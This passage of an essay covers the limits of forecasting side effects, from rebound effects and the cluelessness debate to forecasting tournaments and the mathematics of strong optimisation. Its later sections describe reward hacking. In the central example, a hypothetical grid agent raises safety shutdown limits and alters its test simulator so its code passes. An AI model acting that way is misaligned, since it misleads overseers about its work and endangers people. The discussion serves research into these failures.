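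Past measurements help only if the elasticity stays the same. Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender studied American driving from 1966 to 2001 and found that extra driving cancelled about 5% of the fuel savings from better engines in the short run and about 22% in the long run, so most of the savings remained. In Britain, Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated that the price elasticity of demand for light reached about −1.7 in the nineteenth century and then shrank quickly in the twentieth. When light was scarce, people had many uses for more of it, so a better lamp could easily raise fuel use. People whose houses are already well lit have less reason to buy more light when it gets cheaper.

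Safety equipment can produce a similar response, called risk compensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks. Researchers in Munich in the 1980s compared taxis with anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from skidding, to taxis without them. The two groups had about the same number of accidents, and the drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car safety rules had saved no lives overall, because drivers became more reckless and more pedestrians died. But in 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that laws requiring seat belts reduced deaths, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers took less care. A driver's risk of dying is the number of crashes multiplied by the chance of dying in each, so if a belt halves that chance, drivers would have to crash twice as often to lose the whole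 benefit. Pedestrians get no protection from the belt, so any extra crashes would only put them in more danger.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relation in people's behaviour may change when policy changes, because people adjust to the new rules. This argument, now called the Lucas critique, was aimed at economists who used past data to predict the effects of new policies. For example, in many countries, years of high inflation had also been years of low unemployment, and some economists concluded that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation.

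Suppose the relation is:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

If people expect 2% inflation, a rise to 6% might reduce unemployment from 5% to 3%, partly because workers mistake higher wages for a real gain. Once people expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5% but inflation stays at 6%. An economist with data only from the years when people expected 2% would see a reliable relation between inflation and unemployment, and no sign that it was about to fail. Inflation and unemployment rose together in the United States in the 1970s, although the price of oil was also responsible.

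The value of a tailored letter on Freelancer.com was a relation of this kind, because it depended on letters taking effort to write, and the new tool removed that effort. Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and believe, which should change less than the habits those wants and beliefs produce. But the critique does not show how far any particular relation will shift, and many still hold well enough to be useful after a policy changes.

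### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Better models of behaviour still can't include discoveries that nobody has made. The philosopher Karl Popper thought this put the course of history beyond prediction. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post that quotes from the preface to his 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*, gives his argument in five steps, of which three do most of the work:

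1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.

In the remaining steps, Popper concluded that no scientific theory of history can support such predictions, and that "historicism" therefore fails. This was his word for theories, above all Marxism, whose proponents claim to have found laws of historical development. He supported step 2 by arguing that if people could anticipate today what they will discover tomorrow, they would already know it today. He admitted that this was not a full proof, and later published one, which he said showed that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

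Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the short version of the argument is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows any of it now. A teacher could likewise tell a class that they won't know the answers to the questions they don't know the answers to, but this would not show that the exam contains any such questions. The objection is logically correct, but the article also accepts that people have made an enormous number of unexpected discoveries and thinks this will probably continue. A planner can rely on that record even without a proof that future discoveries will be unexpected.

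The first two steps also don't fully support step 3. It follows only for the details of those parts of history that depend on new knowledge. Some people predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. Popper himself says that his argument still allows social theories to be tested by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. People needed a new discovery to predict the ozone hole, but not to predict a rebound in energy use or the harm from leaded petrol or free cover letters, so Popper's argument excuses fewer people than it might seem to. New knowledge can also repair harm, as the substitutes for CFCs did, so a pessimistic forecast may fail for the same reason as an optimistic one.

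People can sometimes know in advance that their actions will have effects they can't predict. In *Consequences Unintended and Unanticipated*, Corcoran distinguishes "predictably unpredictable" outcomes from "radically unpredictable" ones, which people don't even realise they can't predict. The unknown reactions of a durable new chemical are predictably unpredictable, which is a reason to monitor it. Monitoring doesn't remove the Collingridge dilemma, however, because the chemical may already be widespread by the time measurements show harm.

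### When unknown effects cancel out

A more radical worry is that the unknown effects of any action are so large that nobody can tell whether it does good overall. Suppose somebody helps an old woman across the road. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), points out that this slightly delays both of them, and then the people whose paths they cross. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, with a different life and different descendants. The effect on the world is almost certainly much larger than the value of the help.

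In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) sets out his argument as follows. Starting the Holocaust changed who was later born on a huge scale, so most of its consequences are unknown, and a consequentialist could hardly tell whether it was wrong. But it was obviously wrong, so consequentialism must be false.

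Greaves shows that the unknown good and bad effects of an act don't cancel out over time. If an act has *n* independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of *n*. With 10,000 effects, it is about 80 units, which is small compared with 10,000 but large compared with the value of helping one old woman cross the road safely.

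The unknown effects of an action can cancel out in its expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Helping an old woman might lead to the birth of a dictator in the next century, but not helping her might do so too, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely than the other. These two possibilities therefore don't change the comparison between helping and not helping. Suppose the help is worth 1 unit, and the unknown effects follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 100. The chance that helping turns out better overall is then only about 50.4%, but its expected benefit is still exactly 1.

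This reply depends on some version of the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give equal probability to possibilities when their evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the rule, and it does lead to contradictions if people apply it everywhere. Someone who knows only that a book has a single-colour cover could give red a probability of one half (red or not red) or one in ten (if they list ten colours). Greaves answers that these contradictions show only that the rule has limits. Nobody rejects it for a coin they know nothing about, and doctors rely on something like it when they interpret medical trials. She admits that nobody yet knows exactly where the limits are, but thinks the matching stories about the old woman are clearly within them. I find no comparable contradiction in those stories, because each has one natural counterpart.

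 *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her line between easy and hard cases and concludes that the problem is worse than she allows.

Other replies put less weight on the principle. *Clues for Consequentialists* (Burch-Brown, 2014) argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so people can have good reason to follow them even if they can't trace the consequences of any single act. *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (Dorsey, 2012) compares Lenman's argument with scepticism about knowledge of the external world. Few people decide that there is no external world because they can't answer the sceptic, and Dorsey thinks cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than such scepticism does.

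### When they do not cancel

Greaves thinks the real difficulty is what she calls complex cluelessness. People have some reasons to think the unknown effects of one option are systematically better, other reasons to think they are systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bednets. The standard estimate of its benefits counts the deaths of children under five that the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population, both directly and by affecting how many children families then choose to have, and people disagree about whether a larger population is good or bad. Greaves also cites Emily Clough's concern that when outsiders pay for health services, governments may provide less themselves and citizens may stop demanding more.

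The case for thinking the world is overpopulated rests on different evidence from the case for thinking it is underpopulated, so the two need not be given equal weight. Suppose the nets' direct benefit is worth 1 unit, and their long-run effect is either +3, with probability *p*, or −3. The expected total is then 6*p* − 2. If the evidence allows any *p* between 0.3 and 0.7, the expected total could be anywhere from −0.2 to 2.2, and reasonable people can disagree about whether to give out the nets.

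Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and compares rules for acting on that set. A liberal rule permits any option unless some alternative is better on every probability in the set, so it would permit both giving and not giving. A restrictive rule forbids an option if an alternative is better on even one of them, so it would forbid both and leave a donor with no permitted option. She leaves open a simpler answer, that people should settle on one probability and act on it.

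Actions at scale are more often of this complex kind, because their many effects can share a direction. A million independent effects of one unit each, equally likely to be good or bad, typically produce a net gain or loss of about 800 units. If each effect instead has a 50.5% chance of being bad, the expected result is a loss of 10,000 units. A bias that nobody could detect in a single case would therefore produce an expected loss about 12 times as large as the typical effect of chance.

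### Whether surprises lean towards harm

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that reforms backfire only occasionally and that many side effects are welcome. In a reply reported by Econlib, the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman says that Hirschman relies on a count of successes and failures, when the dispute is about whether anyone can count them reliably. Friedman says that nobody knows whether unforeseen effects are mostly good or bad, and that a policy that depends on their being good relies on hope. But the same ignorance should trouble anyone who assumes they are bad, especially since doing nothing also has effects that people fail to foresee.

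Econlib's *A Second Order Examination of Unintended Consequences* goes further and claims that surprises tend to be harmful. It gives the example of somebody with no medical training locked in a warehouse of drugs with a very sick stranger. A drug chosen at random might help, but there are far more ways to harm a body than to heal it. The article applies the same reasoning to policymakers, concluding that those who interfere with a complex society they don't understand will usually make it worse, unless they keep to a few basic measures comparable to first aid.

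The biologist R. A. Fisher gave a similar intuition a mathematical form in 1930. He imagined an organism with *n* traits, at a distance *d* from the ideal combination, and a mutation that moves it a distance *r* in a random direction. When *n* is large, the chance that the mutation brings it closer to the ideal is about

1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*d*)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. With 100 traits and *d* = 1, a mutation of size 0.01 helps 48% of the time, one of size 0.1 helps 31% of the time, and one of size 0.4 helps only 2% of the time. So random changes lean heavily towards harm when they are large and the organism is already close to its ideal, but hardly at all when they are small.

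The model is only an analogy for societies. Nobody can measure how far a society is from its best state, or get everyone to agree on what that state is. People also adjust after a change, as the Yir Yoront did, and keep the parts they like. Still, the model gives a reason to worry more about large changes than small ones, and more about changing things that work well than things that are already failing.

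Case records can't easily show whether unexpected effects are more often good or bad. A commenter on Econlib's discussion of Friedman observed that people generally claim a decision's unexpected benefits as part of the plan. If that is common, good surprises are missing from the records. Another commenter asked what medieval doctors should have done according to the warehouse argument, since modern doctors might know much less if their predecessors had never tried anything. That is a fair defence of experiments, though mainly of small ones, where a mistake harms few people and others can still learn from it.

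## How well social and technological change has been forecast

Hindsight can mislead, so the best evidence of foresight comes from forecasts written down in advance. Most of the forecasts researchers have scored are about whether a trend will continue or whether a machine will exist by a certain date, and far fewer are about how a machine will affect society.

### Social scientists and the first year of the pandemic

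The psychologist Igor Grossmann founded a group in 2020 to test how well social scientists can predict changes in American society. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, reports the results of its two tournaments. Teams could forecast up to 12 monthly measures:

- life satisfaction, positive feeling and negative feeling, all estimated from Twitter posts;
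- support for Democrats, support for Republicans, and political polarisation;
- explicit and implicit bias against Asian Americans, against African Americans, and about women's careers.

In the first tournament, 86 teams received data from January 2017 to March 2020 and made 359 forecasts, each covering the twelve months from May 2020. The second covered the last six of those months. Teams could use data up to September 2020, and 120 of them, including 34 new ones, supplied 546 forecasts. The organisers scored each forecast as follows:

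score = average error of the forecast ÷ average month-to-month change in the past data

A score of 1 means the forecast missed by as much as the measure used to move in a typical month, and lower scores are better. The scientists scored above 1 on nine of the 12 measures in the first tournament and eight in the second. This standard is harsh because the past data came mostly from before the pandemic, so comparisons with other forecasts for the same months are more useful.

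The organisers gave the data for the first tournament to 802 members of the public, and overall the scientists' forecasts were no more accurate than theirs. The scientists did better on life satisfaction, polarisation and the two measures of bias about women's careers, but the evidence of a difference was strong only for life satisfaction. The organisers also tried three simple statistical methods: predicting the historical average, extending a straight line through past data, and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes like those seen before. The scientists beat all three on one measure in the first tournament and on five in the second. For polarisation in the second tournament, the straight line's error was only about half the scientists'.

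In the first tournament, the scientists made larger errors in the first six months than in the last six, although forecasts usually become less accurate further into the future. Many of the measures jumped when the pandemic began and then moved back towards normal. The scientists had kept their forecasts close to the last few values before the jump, so their errors shrank as the measures moved back. Newer data also helped teams that took part in both tournaments, who forecast the same winter more accurately in October than in May.

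The more accurate teams tended to use past data instead of theory alone, and simple models instead of complex ones. They also tended to have members from several disciplines, to have published on the topic, and to have entered forecasting tournaments before. More confident teams were no more accurate. Together, these characteristics explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy after the organisers adjusted for how hard each measure was to forecast.

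The scientists might have done better in a calmer year, and they were volunteers who won no money for accuracy. But the organisers had chosen measures that existing theories linked to epidemics or isolation, and those theories gave the teams little advantage. One explanation the organisers offer is that social scientists mostly study individuals and small groups, and their findings may not hold for a whole society. The teams were not asked to predict the effects of a particular policy or invention, so the tournaments test only part of the ability to foresee side effects.

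### Predicting the results of experiments

Experts forecast better when someone else has already narrowed the question. For *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) paid people online to press two keys in turn as often as they could, and varied the incentives. They asked 208 academic experts to predict how well 15 of the incentives would work. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Senior and highly cited experts were no more accurate than the rest. As a group, the experts were better than non-experts at predicting the amount of effort, but not at ranking the incentives.

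Averaging works because individual errors partly cancel. If 100 forecasters make independent errors of about 10 points each, their average will typically be wrong by about 1 point. Averaging doesn't remove errors that forecasters share. A sizeable minority of the experts expected people to work less for a tiny payment than for none, as some earlier research had suggested, which helped make the average forecast too low. People who received one cent per 1,000 points pressed keys about a quarter more often than people who received nothing.

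*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) draws on 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast predicted the effects quite well, although forecasters tended to expect larger effects than the researchers found. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

These results are more encouraging than those from the tournaments, but the researchers had decided in advance which action to take and which effect to measure. Someone releasing a product to a billion people has to work out which effects to ask about. The researchers also changed only one thing for a limited group, while the rest of society carried on as before.

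### Scoring old predictions about technology

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the year 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate the forecasts, and about 45% counted as accurate. Cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business were rated well, while human hibernation was rated poorly. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, because they seem to have expected 90–95% of the list to come true. He adds that nobody knows how good 45% is, since nobody asked other experts in 1967 to assess the same list.

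Other attempts have produced very different hit rates, and much of the difference comes from the scoring. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 statements from the 1990s about land warfare in 2020, from sources that included a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each statement between 0 and 1, and the average was 0.76. The hit rate is 81% if every statement that scored at least 0.5 counts as correct, and 89% if it is enough that researchers were still making progress in the direction described.

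A statement got full marks if a tested system existed in any technologically developed country by 2020, even if no army used it. Fye and colleagues (2013) applied a stricter rule to forecasts that gave a date. The event had to happen within 30% of the forecast period on either side of that date, so a forecast made in 2000 about 2020 had to come true between 2014 and 2026. Only 14% of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead passed, though many of the others may have described something that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

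Scorers also disagree about vague and cautious statements. Kott and Perconti left out vague claims such as "growing role of information". When a forecaster wrote that a technology might be available if research went well, Kott and Perconti scored this as a prediction that it would be. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, does not score statements that something "may" happen. Neither approach shows whether forecasters knew how likely they were to be wrong, because that requires probabilities, which few futurists gave.

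Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold predictions about computers, has claimed to be right 86% of the time. Luu scored the list of predictions behind that claim and got 7%. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that volunteers scored a different set of his predictions and could not decide slightly more than a tenth of them. It judges Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment, and notes that being right 30% of the time would be far better than chance for predictions as specific as his. Luu also gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, but mostly for very conservative predictions, so a hit rate means little without knowing how hard the predictions were.

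For *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky (2022) commissioned researchers to find predictions in the non-fiction of three science fiction writers and rate how far each one departed from conventional wisdom. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were right about half the time and Robert Heinlein about 35% of the time, usually about events at least 30 years away. Karnofsky thinks this record is good enough to justify taking careful long-range forecasts seriously. That seems fair for forecasts of what machines will be able to do, which were the ones that interested him. The scorers put predictions about technology and culture in a separate category, which Karnofsky describes on his blog, Cold Takes, as the least relevant to his question, but these predictions are the most relevant to side effects.

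All these scores also leave out the effects that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call it a profound limitation that they did not count technologies that arrived without a forecast. A 1930 list of predictions about refrigerators could have scored 100% without mentioning damage to the ozone layer.

### What people expected of the telephone

In the 1970s the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his colleagues carried out one of the few studies of forecasts about social effects. They gathered predictions about the telephone written between 1876 and the Second World War and compared them with what happened. Alexander Graham Bell did remarkably well. In 1878, when customers mostly rented telephones in pairs to connect two places, he described a network of wires that would link homes, shops and factories through a central office.

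Some people expected the telephone to defeat crime, mainly journalists and reformers rather than the people developing the system or experts in policing. The telephone helped people call the police, but it also helped criminals arrange their business. Its effect on cities was also mixed. It made skyscrapers more practical, because offices no longer needed messengers to carry every note up and down, but it also helped firms and families move out of the centre.

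Pool thought the best forecasters had combined technical knowledge with an understanding of who would pay for the service. This is plausible, but Bell's forecast was partly a business plan that his company later carried out. Developers were less reliable about effects they did not control. John Carty, AT&T's chief engineer, predicted that a world telephone system would give all peoples a common language and join them in one brotherhood.

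The surviving stories may also overstate how often optimists were right. American Heritage's *Hindsight Foresight and No Sight* recounts how a friend told Theodore Vail, later AT&T's most important executive, that his plan failed the test of common sense. Vail ignored him and succeeded. A history of the telephone is much less likely to mention people who ignored similar advice and went bankrupt.

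### Why effects are harder to forecast than trends or dates

Forecasting a trend requires past data and a judgement about whether the same forces will continue. Such forecasts can fail, as they did in 2020, but simple methods exist and forecasters soon learn how large their errors are.

The date of an invention depends on a trend and on the point at which the technology becomes practical. Small errors in the trend can cause large errors in the date. Suppose a device will sell widely once its cost falls to a hundredth of today's. That takes 16 years if the cost falls by 25% a year, but 28 years if it falls by 15%. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Albright suggests this was because computing was already getting steadily cheaper in 1967.

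To forecast a second-order effect, a forecaster first has to think of it, and then has to predict that people will adopt the technology, how they will use it, and how everyone else will respond. A forecaster with an 80% chance of getting each of those three predictions right has about a 51% chance of getting them all right. There are usually no past data on the effect, because the technology is new.

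The limited historical evidence fits this order. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what later happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and technical expertise made little difference. *Asking the wrong questions* (Evans, 2017) describes Evans's grandfather, whose predictions covered much of the modern world but who could not imagine in the 1950s why his daughter wanted a job.

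The order has exceptions. A good theory of how people will respond can make an effect easier to forecast than a volatile trend. Spence's theory, for example, made the effect of nearly effortless cover letters fairly predictable, while every forecaster can get a monthly poll wrong. But such theories are available for only some effects.

### Whether AI will foresee its own side effects

One hopeful view is that even if people are poor at forecasting social and technological change, capable AI systems will be much better at it. They can read far more than any person, consider thousands of possible effects, and run the same analysis before every decision. If this view is right, the systems that cause large side effects could also warn about them.

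AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. In ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, models and people estimate the probability of future events. They are graded by Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all the questions. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and perfect forecasts score 0. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Extending the trend, the institute expected models to catch up around late 2026. Newer models may already have done so. In a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus in summer 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants.

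Language models can also predict the results of experiments. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters. It was just as high for unpublished experiments, which could not have been in the model's training data. But GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects, and it was much less accurate on a separate group of very large studies, some of which measured behaviour outside surveys.

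Experts have also repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve, which is a reason not to dismiss the hopeful reply. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on a test of competition mathematics. They expected the best model to get about 13% by June 2022, and it got 50%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts for the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters said 2.3% and the AI experts said 8.6%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores.

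The same record is a reason to worry that the people who have to prepare for AI will underestimate it and prepare too late. Even correct forecasts of its abilities would not be enough, because its effects can still be misjudged. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, for example, was more accurate about what software would be able to do than about how it would affect radiologists. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training them, because within five years, or perhaps ten, software would read scans better than they did. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but almost a decade later American hospitals were still short of radiologists.

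Forecasting contests don't yet test the ability that matters most here, which is thinking of side effects nobody has considered. Organisers need questions they can settle soon and without argument, such as whether a government will fall by December, so whoever writes the question has already thought of the possible event. A system could get an excellent Brier score and still fail to identify the risk that an apparently harmless gas might damage the upper atmosphere.

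Researchers could test for this more directly by training a model only on texts from before 1930 and asking it to list the dangers of CFCs. They would also have to count false alarms, because a model that lists 500 dangers for every new chemical will include some real ones without helping anyone identify them. Some effects would probably still be impossible to predict because, as Popper argued, nobody can predict future scientific discoveries by reasoning alone. An AI system could run experiments to make those discoveries sooner, but experiments take time, and someone has to decide that the question is worth investigating.

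The case for AI is stronger for hazards that somebody already understands. A system that had read the Egyptian surveys could have warned the planners of the Diama dam about schistosomiasis, at almost no cost. But it could not have made them act on the warning, just as Henderson could not stop the sale of leaded petrol.

Faster change also leaves less time to forecast. Suppose that the use of a product doubles every *d* months and that people need *m* months to notice a harm after it begins. By the time they notice, use will have grown by a factor of

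2^(*m*/*d*)

If a side effect takes two years to notice and use doubles every year, use grows fourfold in the meantime. If use doubles every three months, it grows 256-fold, unless the market runs out of new users first. AI could shorten both the time to notice (*m*) and the doubling time (*d*). If it shortened both by the same proportion, the growth factor would stay the same.

But better analysis can't shorten every delay, because some harms, such as those from lead and resistant bacteria, take years to develop. If chatbots change how well children learn to write, nobody will have direct evidence of the full effect until those children are older, however quickly an AI system can analyse their essays.

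## What mathematical models say about strong optimisation

A system that compares more options before acting can find better ones, but it also has more chances to pick one that only looks better. If it acts on its own forecasts, it chooses the option with the best forecast, and that option is more likely than most to have a harm the system missed. Overly hopeful forecasts get no such special weight in a forecasting contest, because someone else chooses the questions.

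### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is correct on average. Suppose ten options have the same true value, and the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. The best-looking option is then overrated by about 1.5 units on average. A formula in Cook (2022), *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the result for any number *n* of options:

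expected overrating = *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) d*x*

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is its cumulative probability. The result is about 3.2 units for 1,000 options and 4.9 for a million, so the overrating keeps growing as the search widens, but more and more slowly.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the option with the highest estimate, which is the one chosen, with the truly best option. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large. The best option's error is zero on average, so the chosen option's average error can't be below zero.

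The curse is weaker when the options differ a lot, because the best one then usually has the highest estimate. If three options are really worth −1, 0 and 1, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates the chosen option by 0.54 units on average. The original article gave the second figure as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after finding a mistake in their simulation. Errors that all the estimates share also do less damage. If an oil company misjudges how much oil is in a field, the estimates for all its drilling plans rise or fall together, so picking the highest estimate doesn't select for that error.

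An overrated option can still be the right choice. Suppose the true values also follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. The best-looking of ten options then appears to be worth 2.2 units but is really worth 1.1, while the best-looking of 1,000 appears to be worth 4.6 but is really worth 2.3. Searching more options leads to a larger overestimate but also a better choice.

The choice itself suffers when some estimates are less reliable than others, because an uncertain option can leapfrog a better one. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, illustrates this with a charity evaluator comparing programmes whose true effects have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. Suppose programme A has an estimate of 300 lives with a typical error of 200, and programme B has an estimate of 150 with a typical error of 50.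 Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what people believed beforehand. For bell curves centred on zero, this means multiplying the estimate by

100² ÷ (100² + error²)

This reduces A to 60 lives and B to 120, so B is the better choice.

The correction works if the decision-maker knows how much the true values vary and how large the errors are. Ben-Haim asks where these probabilities come from. Finding them is a serious problem for new technologies that have no track record. Without the correction, a search tends to favour unfamiliar options because their effects are the hardest to estimate.

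### When a measure becomes a target

The optimiser's curse is a mild form of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For AI, the measure is the proxy objective. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to break down once authorities tried to use them for control.

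Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on a proxy for its designer's goal but badly on the goal itself. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat went round in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race.

Joar Skalse and colleagues formally defined an unhackable proxy in 2022, and *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress* (2026) summarises their definition. A proxy is unhackable only if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Few useful proxies meet this very strict standard. But *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a proxy's being hackable doesn't show that the agent's final policy is harmful, let alone catastrophic.

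The harm from strong optimisation depends partly on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the proxy score as the true value plus an error. If the error is independent of the true value and light-tailed, meaning huge errors are extremely rare, selecting for higher scores can raise the true value without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning huge errors are much more common than under a bell curve, the highest scores come almost entirely from errors, and the true value hardly improves.

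A rough example shows how searching harder can make the result worse. Suppose true values follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one point, and one option in 1,000 has a fault that adds a random amount, up to a million points, to its score. If a system compares ten options, there is a 99% chance that none is faulty, and it picks one worth about 1.5 points. If it compares 10,000, it will almost certainly find some faulty options and pick the one with the largest fault, whose true value is about zero on average.

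### Why unnamed values fall

In that example the stronger search does no worse than picking at random. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how optimisation can leave people worse off than before it started. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world, but a robot's proxy objective includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a limited shared resource, so eventually the robot can increase one only by reducing another.

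The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. The overall value is the sum of these four attributes, but users' attention and screen space are limited, so the sum of the attributes' squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and content diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer puts only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy objective.

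Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. As the system moves resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy score is then 10, and the system can increase it further. If no attribute can go below zero, the system stops when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The proxy score and the total value are then both about 14.1, so the total is lower than at the start.

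The proof that unnamed attributes end up at their minimum is simple. As long as one of them is above its minimum, the robot can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a named attribute, which raises the proxy score. The score therefore can't be at its highest until every unnamed attribute is at its minimum. The robot reduces diversity and well-being only because they take resources it could use to raise the score.

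Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this need not be a disaster. If the minimum is tolerable, the person may even end up better off. But they show that the loss can be arbitrarily large if two further conditions hold. At least one unnamed attribute must be able to fall far enough, and states of the world that are too extreme in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for example, if each attribute becomes less valuable, relative to the resources it requires, as it increases. Under these conditions, the loss occurs whichever attributes the designer names, as long as some are missing.

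The model fits some side effects better than others. It fits advertising on a page, where more advertising leaves less room for everything else. But refrigerators and the ozone layer didn't obviously compete for a resource, and once chemists had developed substitutes for CFCs, people could have both. When a harm is a by-product like this, a better design can remove the conflict that the model assumes.

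### How much a designer would have to specify

A designer might hope to avoid these losses by describing what people want in more detail. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much detail would be enough. In its model, the designer's true reward gives every possible outcome a number between −1 and 1. This reward is too complicated to write down, so the designer gives the agent a proxy. The agent learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

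The proxy in this model is a "consequentialist" objective, which judges only outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. A designer could instead train an AI system to imitate people, but an outcome-based objective lets the designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. For the same reason, the agent may use methods that the designer never considered.

The running example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading is too high. The agent therefore raises the limits that trigger these shutdowns, and alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The grid has fewer outages until it suffers a catastrophic one. An engineer who noticed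 this could rule it out, but there are too many possible failures of this kind to list in advance.

To define a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues use two baselines:

- The contemporary value is the best expected result from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
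- The primordial value is the best expected result from an agent that knows its environment thoroughly but maximises a reward unrelated to what anyone wants. A superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something nobody could live in.

The model assumes that the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. It then sets a safety threshold between the two and defines any expected performance below that threshold as catastrophic. The threshold can be as high as the contemporary value, so a "catastrophe" in this technical sense may be only somewhat worse than leaving things alone. How bad that is depends on how the designer's scale rates the present.

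### Measuring the information

Marklund and colleagues use mutual information to measure how much knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Someone who always reports a fair coin toss correctly provides one bit about the toss, someone who is right 75% of the time provides about 0.19 bits, and someone who guesses provides none. If the designer describes what people want in a message of fixed length, the message must contain at least as many bits as the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward.

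They also use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different one probability distribution is from another. For two events with probabilities *p* and *q*, it is

D(*p* ‖ *q*) = *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

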